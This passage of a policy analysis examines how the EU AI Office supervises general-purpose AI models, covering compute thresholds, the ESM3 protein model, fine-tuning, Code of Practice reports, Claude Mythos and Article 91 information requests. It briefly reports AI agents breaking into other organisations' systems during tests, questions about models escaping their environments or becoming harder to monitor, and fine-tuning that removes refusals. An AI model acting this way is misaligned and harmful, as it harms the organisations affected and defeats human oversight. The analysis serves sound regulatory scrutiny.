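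Hacker and colleagues also doubt that Annex XIII can fix this. To designate a model, the Commission still has to find something equivalent to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a mediocre model that screens job applicants for thousands of employers could discriminate on a very large scale. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

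This criticism is fair for discrimination and disinformation, where harm grows with the number of users. It is much weaker for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because one capable user may be enough to cause harm. A threshold based on reach would also take effect only after release, so it would give the Office no early warning.

### The Commission's review of the threshold

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable approach at present. It says it will keep looking for other criteria that are easy to apply, especially for smaller companies. Article 51(3) requires it to update the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission says in its questions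 and answers that it could adjust the current threshold or add new ones.

The outdated threshold also risks covering too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission's website describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

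Raising the compute threshold would give the Office fewer models to supervise, but it would make efficient models harder to find. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify it. If that model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to find it and designate it individually. A higher threshold therefore makes sense only if the Commission is ready to make such designations.

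LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made the review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, probably those in Annex XIII. The article relays an internal note seen by the news service MLex. It was unclear whether de-prioritised work could still be finished in 2026.

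The Commission can draw on six studies by outside experts that the JRC released in October 2025, some of which propose alternatives to compute. The study on high-impact capabilities in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* suggests combining a model's scores on several benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

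The method uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that looks for patterns in how scores rise and fall together across models. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a single combined score can capture most of the differences between them. The analysis determines each benchmark's weight in that score. The enforcement authority then chooses a reference model, and other models count as having high-impact capabilities if they score at least as high. In a simplified example with equal weights, a model that scored 80, 70, 90 and 90 would have a combined score of 82.5 and would qualify if the reference model had 80.

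Benchmarks would have caught R1, which the compute threshold missed. But they measure general ability, and a high score in competition mathematics is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Frontier models have also come close to full marks on some of them, HumanEval in particular, so the regulator would have to keep replacing the tests. And the provider or the Office can't run them until the model exists, although forecasts from smaller models could give an earlier estimate.

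Another study in the series proposes treating the number of people who use a model as an indicator of systemic risk, and sets out a technical framework for measuring and reporting that number (CADE, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). This could give the Commission a firmer basis for applying the last two criteria in Annex XIII. The studies are advice from outside experts, which the Commission does not have to adopt.

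### ESM3, a protein model

Biological models show how widely designation can apply. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, so it can be used to design proteins that do not occur in nature. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. The 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

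Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that models like ESM3 should have to meet the Act's rules on systemic risk. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon.

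They argue that the Commission can designate ESM3 under Article 51 and Annex XIII, even though the model falls below 10^25 FLOP and so the automatic presumption does not apply. The annex expressly mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which they say suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind. They also cite peer-reviewed work that describes ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design, and Recital 110, which lists lower barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones, among the systemic risks.

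The evidence of danger is thin, as Qureshi and colleagues partly admit. The ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, and nobody tested whether the model helps a real person complete any of the steps. The analysis also combines the difficulties of obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and others consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The Commission would need better evidence to designate the model, though it could commission that evidence.

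The legal objection is harder to answer, because the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model and ESM3 may not be one. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data), should count as general, which supports including ESM3. Recital 99 supports the opposite reading, because its typical examples generate text, audio, images or video. The Act does not specify whether a model can be general within one field.

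The test for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines excludes biological models such as ESM3, which generates proteins. To meet the test, a model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also exclude, for example, a model trained specifically to play chess or to model "weather patterns or physical systems", if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

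Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 does many different things with proteins: it generates new sequences, predicts structures, finds sequences that fit a given structure and identifies functions. They nevertheless conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The guidelines are slightly more flexible than the paper suggests. Paragraph 20 makes an exception for a model that fails the numerical test but shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. To use this exception for ESM3, the Commission could argue that several tasks in protein science count as a wide range, but that looks difficult given its own examples.

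There is also a problem with the compute figure. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. But the usual formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is more than a hundred times lower. The larger figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which would reach it after going through the same data a little more than twice. So the version that anyone can download, on which the paper bases its analysis, probably fails the 10^23 test as well as the language test. The number that makes ESM3 look like a near miss describes a model that the company keeps behind a filter.

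Even if the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, it would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 is probably better than those models at protein design, but it can do almost nothing else that they can. The Act does not specify whether being ahead in one dangerous field is enough.

The paper proposes four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 on a broad reading of "generality", or it could revise the guidelines to include models that are general within one field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to carry systemic risk. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation and revised guidelines, which the Commission could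 do without new legislation. Amending the Act would be slower but more legally secure, since a court might reject a designation based on a strained reading of "general-purpose".

None of these remedies would recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded. The intended safeguard, restricting who can use a model, works only if someone applies it before release.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

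A company can also turn a model that the AI Office supervises into something more dangerous, usually with far less than the third of the original training compute that would make it the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning brings no provider duties. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the original model has no systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

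The rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but compute is an even worse measure of danger for modified models than for new ones. Suppose a company fine-tunes an openly available model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. If training the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company has used about a millionth of the compute that would make it a provider, so it has no duty to notify.

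The original provider keeps its duties, and should have considered such misuse in its own risk assessment. But it may never learn about the modification, and it cannot withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded. One of the JRC studies proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead, which would fit the problem better. Someone would still have to tell the Office about the modified model.

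### Finding a model nobody has reported

The duty to notify also covers developers outside the EU, but a company with no office, staff or assets in Europe may ignore it or not know about it.

If a developer publicizes its model, the Office can find it easily. It can read the technical report, estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, as in the DeepSeek example, and ask why no notification has arrived. It can also watch benchmark rankings and download figures, and hear from its scientific panel, the developer's business customers and insiders. Apart from insiders, almost all of these sources become useful only when the model is public or about to be. If the developer publishes neither parameter nor token counts, the Office has to guess the compute from the model's price, speed and performance.

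Finding an undeclared training run is much harder. The JRC's study of training compute, also in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines the difficulties of verifying both declared and undeclared runs. Large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they leave traces in a data centre's records. But the Office has no power to inspect a data centre in China or the United States, and an electricity bill does not show whether the chips trained one large model or served millions of chatbot users.

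The Office can also request information from companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to requests it had sent in late August for information about safety and security measures. This is the clearest sign so far that the Office looks beyond the companies that signed the Code of Practice. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had failed to notify a model. The Commission can only write to companies it knows about, and it is unlikely to know about an obscure developer with an efficient model.

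By late October 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated any model, either one below the threshold or one whose provider had failed to notify. The Commission may have designated one without announcing it, since the official list where a designated model should appear could not be found.

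## Documents and risk reports that providers submit

A notification doesn't include test results or descriptions of safeguards, but the AI Office can get these from two sets of documents. The AI Act requires technical documentation, which the Office sees only if it asks. Signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter also send the Office risk reports without being asked, and the most informative of these is due on the day a model is released.

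### Technical documentation, on request

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires technical documentation, which the Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI lists its minimum contents, and the first part of the annex applies to all general-purpose models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, the provider must describe the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of AI system it can be built into. It must also describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and data, training compute and energy use.

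The second part applies only to models with systemic risk. It adds:

- a detailed description of how the provider evaluated the model, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for finding the model's limitations
- where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing and of adaptations such as fine-tuning
- where applicable, a detailed description of the system architecture, explaining how the software components fit together

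Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation, but the exemption ends if the model carries systemic risk.

According to the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers the second part of the annex. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but don't have to collect these records in one place until the Office asks. The Office may therefore have to wait while a company assembles them.

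The case for handing over documentation only on request is reasonable for most general-purpose models, which carry no systemic risk, because the Office would gain little from files about them. It is much weaker for the few models that do carry systemic risk. A provider could finish the documentation in January and release the model in February, and the Office would never read about the tests unless it asked. If the provider notified the Office during training, the Office could probably ask before release, but many of the test results would not exist yet.

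Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the requests the Office sent in August 2026 show that it expects providers to have this documentation ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### The company's Framework

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commit to writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. This is the first report they submit under the Code without being asked. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code.

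The core of a Framework is a set of risk tiers. These are levels of capability that the company defines in advance, together with the safeguards it would need at each level. For biological weapons, a company might define them like this:

1. The model gives no more help than a search engine.
2. The model helps a trained biologist work faster.
3. The model can guide a beginner through most of the process.

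The company must be able to measure the tiers, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't specify where any tier should begin or how wide the margin should be.

For each risk with tiers, the company must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may be the earliest warning about dangerous capabilities that the Office gets from any document, since a company can make the estimate before it starts training the model. Its accuracy depends on how well the company understands its own progress.

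Providers must state in the Framework who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this commitment, distinguishes between overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Under one arrangement that satisfies the Code, an executive who does not also run research or product development is in charge of support and monitoring. If a model later causes harm, the Office can tell from the Framework who was responsible for preventing it.

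A signatory must confirm its Framework, meaning that it completes its internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. The Office should therefore receive the Framework about a week before release, even if the signatory uses all the time allowed. A signatory that already has a confirmed Framework may not need a new one for its next model, in which case the Office receives only any updates.

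The Code's deadline of two weeks before release applies to the Framework, and the company can finish assessing the model itself as late as the day before release. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* mistakenly applies the two-week deadline to the full risk assessment.

### The Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. It describes how the company developed the model, what the model can do, how people are expected to use it, and how the company intends it to behave. The company must include the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

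The report then goes through the model's systemic risks. Four of them are compulsory for every signatory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
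- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as discrimination or harm to democratic processes. For each risk, it estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may use a verbal rating such as "moderate". It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have done everything they can to bring out the model's abilities.

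The evidence for these estimates is probably the most useful part of the report. Signatories must provide all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how they ran and scored each evaluation, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. Five is not many. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of test runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one such run is

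1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

With 300 samples the chance would be about 95%. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to supply more random samples if the Office asks. But the company decides which runs qualify, and the Office must suspect a problem before it knows to ask.

The company must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Suppose a company argues that its model's cyber risk is acceptable because a filter blocks almost all malicious requests. A reliable way around the filter would undermine the argument, so the company should list that possibility in the report and update the report if somebody finds one.

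In the report, the company must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ in capabilities and tendencies. It must also report anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes models much more efficient. The Office can therefore learn about a company's next model before the company has to submit a report on it.

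Companies can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score materially higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. Such a model needs no outside evaluation and no public summary. This is sensible for small variants of a well-tested model. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

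### When the Office receives them

The European Commission's chapter sets the following deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| Office receives the Framework or an update of it | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Company reassesses its Framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework inadequate or not followed |
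| Office receives the Model Report | By the time of release |
| Permitted delay for the Model Report or an update | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report sent without delay |
| Company updates the report for a change it makes to the model | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Company updates the report for other reasons, such as a serious incident | Within a reasonable time |
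| Office receives an updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |

For example, a company that writes its first Framework for a new model and notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 must confirm the Framework by 31 May and give it to the Office by 7 June. If it releases the model on 1 September, the Model Report is due that day. With the maximum delay, the full report could arrive on 22 September, three weeks after the release.

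The company can use the delay only if the Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report justifying the release and describing any changes to the wider risk landscape, but this report doesn't have to include the test results or describe the safeguards. During those three weeks, the Office could read why the company considers the model safe enough but might have little to check that claim against.

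Updates can also arrive late. If the company confirms an updated report on 30 November and releases a stronger version of the model on 1 December, the Office may not receive the report until 7 December, even without the 15-day delay. The company doesn't have to make the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

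Companies often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so submitting the report to the AI Office on launch day is convenient for them. With an earlier deadline, the Office would sometimes receive a report on a version that nobody ends up using. That seems tolerable, since the company could correct the report afterwards, and even a draft two weeks before release would give the Office time to ask about a worrying result.

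Outsiders can't easily tell how companies have used these rules. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expected a frontier company to prepare the first required Model Report in spring 2026. If he was right, that was late, because the duties had applied to new models since August 2025.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows what the Office would gain from a Model Report, and how a company can have a very capable model without having to submit one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. It gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. CMS has little doubt that Mythos would qualify as a model with systemic risk.

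An article on the legal site Mondaq treats this restricted access as an example of what the Code recommends, and the Code does suggest staged access as a safeguard. But the Code ties the deadline for the Model Report to release on the EU market, and Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU that April, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. A Commission spokesman said the Code obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce the risks even of a service that might not be offered in Europe. So the Office could expect Anthropic to have assessed the risks, but the Code set no date for Anthropic to send it the Model Report.

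In May the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that it had held discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access to Mythos. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli expressed her "hope" that Anthropic would have taken all precautions to keep its commitments under the Code if it released the model to the general public. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a later version, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. An unprompted report would have been most useful in the months between.

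If Anthropic made a model like Mythos generally available in the EU, the Office would already have the notification and the Framework. The table shows what else the Office would receive under the Code on the day of release, and what the public would be entitled to see.

| Information about the model | Full Model Report | Interim report only | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company considers the risks acceptable | Detailed | Detailed | High-level assessment results |
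| Results of the relevant evaluations | All of them | Not required | High-level assessment results |
| Random samples from each evaluation | At least five | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards and their limitations | Described | Not required | High-level description |
| Reports by outside evaluators | If available | Not required | Not required |
| Development plans for six months | High-level description | Not required | Not required |

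From the full report, the Office could learn what share of the vulnerabilities in a test Mythos found, but it would need access to the model to rerun the test or try a different one. It would have only a high-level description of the architecture unless it asked for more, and no information yet about what the general public did with the model.

Anthropic would not have to send the AI Office a Model Report on a model it used only internally, however capable, until it put the model on the market. The Code still commits signatories to continue developing or using a model, including internally, only if they find its risks acceptable. In the report on a released model, they must also describe how they use that model to develop or test others.

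### What the company publishes

AI companies commonly publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The Code doesn't mention system cards, but it requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

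A detailed system card may give outsiders far more information than such a summary has to, and the Office can read it like anyone else. But the company chooses what goes into a system card, while the Model Report must include a fixed list of contents. The company also can't redact the Office's copy of the report unless national security law requires it. For example, if a company tested Mythos on secret software vulnerabilities, it could have good reason to leave the details out of its system card, but it would have to give the Office the results and explain how it obtained them.

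The public version is still useful for supervision because outsiders can read it, unlike the confidential Model Report. A security researcher reading a system card may notice that the company never tested an obvious kind of attack, and can tell the Office. The Office could also compare the two documents and find, for instance, that a company called a risk low in public but gave the Office a much less confident estimate.

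### Companies that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the safety chapter, such as Meta, doesn't have to write a Framework or Model Report in the Code's format or send either by the Code's deadlines. It still has the same duties under the Act, including the Annex XI documentation.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. For example, a company might explain that it has no risk tiers for manipulation and describe what it does instead. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the Office will know less about how they comply.

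In practice, the Office will probably judge all providers against the Code, including those that haven't signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Mätzler writes that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A provider that hasn't signed can therefore choose a different method, but it will probably have to explain why that method works as well as the Code's.

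Signatories and non-signatories submit different documents, but the difference in timing matters more. Around the day of release, the Office should have at least an interim report from a signatory but may have only a notification from a non-signatory.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Under the Code, the company chooses most of the tests, defines the risk tiers, sets the safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has a financial interest in deciding that it is.

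In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces the Act using definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. She writes that what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing are choices as well as technical findings, and that providers don't have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring companies to make particular ones.

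Companies' risk reports are hard to compare when they set different thresholds for the same test. Suppose two companies use the same test of biological knowledge, but one requires its strongest safeguards for models that score above 60% and the other for models that score above 80%. A model that scores 70% would need those safeguards only at the first company. Each company could justify its threshold carefully, and the Office would have no official threshold to use in deciding whether both are defensible.

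Signatories to the Code have to justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and describe in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. The Office can also ask for records of other key decisions, so Martino Lena's point about disclosure is too strong when applied to what signatories tell the Office. But signatories don't have to publish most of this information, and the Code does not expressly require them to explain why they stopped testing when they did.

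Companies risk a fine if they mislead the Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office may also evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is insufficient. These powers should deter a company from inventing test results or hiding bad ones. The risk of a fine is clearest for answers to formal requests. It is less certain that the same ground for a fine covers a false statement in a Model Report that the Office never formally requested. The Office could avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the same information.

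However, fines for false information do little about lenient judgement. A company that honestly reports a 70% score and explains its 80% threshold has not misled anyone. The Commission would have to show that the company's assessment was inadequate under Article 55, which is harder than showing that a number is wrong.

The Code's requirement of outside evaluation addresses this problem better. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" or they search early and cannot find any. These evaluators can find abilities that the company's own tests missed, and the company must include their available reports in the Model Report. But the company still applies its own acceptance criteria and decides whether to release the model.

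Companies also have limited freedom in setting those criteria. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, so the Office can object if a company's methods lag behind the field. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office also told signatories in July 2026 that they could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions. These clauses let a company argue that its model adds little to the risk that other models already create. If companies could use that argument freely, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

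### A report is not a licence

A company does not need the Office's permission to release a model, so sending a Model Report does not start an approval procedure. The company can release the model as soon as the Office receives the report, without waiting for a reply. The Office has no deadline for reading the report.

Signatories to the Code promise to release a model only if they themselves have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market. The Framework must describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences this decision. A company that gives such input no role can meet the requirement by saying so.

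Because there is no approval procedure, a company also can't treat the Office's silence as clearance. The Commission could read a report months after release, conclude that the company had underestimated a risk, and ask it under Article 93 to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such measures work reasonably well for a model on the company's own servers, where the company can change it or switch it off, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

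Prior approval would give the Office time to act in such cases, but the Office would need enough experts to review every major model without delaying releases for months. Officials within the Office already considered it understaffed in April 2026, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites. A more modest change would be a short waiting period after the full Model Report arrives, which would let the Office read the test results before the public could use the model, without requiring its approval.

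## Formal requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and answers from any provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the provider has signed the Code of Practice. The AI Office can therefore seek information that companies leave out of their reports, as long as it knows what to ask for. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and first used it about three weeks later.

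### How a request works

Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 doesn't describe what this involves, and it doesn't require the Office to offer a dialogue or the provider to take part, so a request can arrive without warning. A dialogue is often useful, though, because the Office can find out which records the provider keeps, and the provider can explain that a document the Office wants doesn't exist but another contains the same information.

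Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as test results. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This could include server logs, the provider's instructions to an outside tester, or an explanation that the provider has to write because no document exists.

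In the request, the Commission must:

- state its legal basis and purpose
- specify the information it wants
- set a deadline
- mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum deadline, so the Commission could allow a few days for a single number and two months for a large set of records. The Commission has to specify the information it wants, and that information has to be necessary, so it can't demand everything a company knows about a model.

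The provider or its representative must answer a request for information. If the provider is a company, the people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes must answer. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors or omissions. National authorities and the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request.

The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't answer or that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so the fine should be far smaller for answering a week late than for never answering.

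The Commission can fine a company for a faulty answer only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose the Commission asks for the results of every test of a model's hacking ability, and the company sends the results of eight tests out of ten. If the company held back the other two because they were embarrassing, it acted intentionally. If it missed them because nobody looked in the folder where they were stored, it was probably negligent. But if an outside tester ran those two tests and never told the company about them, the company may have done nothing wrong, even though the Office lacks the results.

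Article 91 provides for only one kind of request to model providers, and they have to answer it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* instead describes two steps. If a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one. Euractiv may be describing how the Commission intends to proceed, or the separate rules for AI systems. Mondaq notes that under those rules, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, only one that the Commission issues by formal decision.

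### Who received the first requests

On 31 July, two days before its powers began, Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

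The Commission sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, three days after the interview appeared, probably because Virkkunen also wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

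Accounts also differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

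On 1 September the Commission said that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies on two main subjects, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Arab 48's report of more than 30 companies answering questions about safety and security therefore seems to have combined the two groups.

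The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with European news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also names Google and says the Commission asked all the large developers about their safety measures.

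Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission hadn't sent the request for information to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A provider that didn't receive one may have been more forthcoming than those that did. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early, but it also means the Office may have only informal answers from some of them.

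### Security, outside testing and monitoring

The safety requests covered three subjects. On security, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and the buildings and hardware that house them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that this was mainly about preventing people, or an AI, from stealing a model. In October she told the scientific panel that the Commission had also asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

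The Commission asked how much access developers give independent testers and what developers do with outside safety recommendations. A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model even if the testers had two days and could use only the public version. The Office needs to know what access the testers had to judge how far it can rely on their findings.

The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should be done. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said that models have become so advanced that assessing them requires a lot of expertise and enough time. Article 91 lets the Commission request information, not set testing standards, so the guidance probably isn't binding by itself. But companies that received the guidance will find it harder to argue later that they didn't know what the Office expected.

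Article 55 of the Act doesn't specify that outsiders must do the testing of very capable models. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, so Virkkunen slightly overstated the law in November when she described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code could answer that it tests its models thoroughly in-house, and the Office would then have to argue that this isn't good enough.

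The third subject was how companies monitor the use of their models after release. The answers could show whether and how quickly a company would notice misuse, such as a criminal group using its model to attack hospitals.

All three subjects concern how a company works in general, so the answers should also help the Office with future models. If the Office learns in October that a company gives testers only two days to test a model, it can raise the problem before the company's next release.

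### Training data and copyright

The Commission sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv. The Commission asked these developers to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Many of the published summaries contained little detail.

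These requests have little to do with dangerous capabilities, but they show that the power is easiest to use when the Office can already see what is missing. Providers have to publish the training summary, so anyone can see when one is missing and the Office knows exactly which document to ask for, but there is no similar public sign when a safety test is missing.

### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

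On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen announced this to four Portuguese news outlets in Lisbon the following Monday. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices.

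A Commission spokesperson later gave a similar list, according to an article on the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The list included changes to the companies' risk assessments and to their security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which the scientific panel had discussed at a special meeting four weeks earlier.

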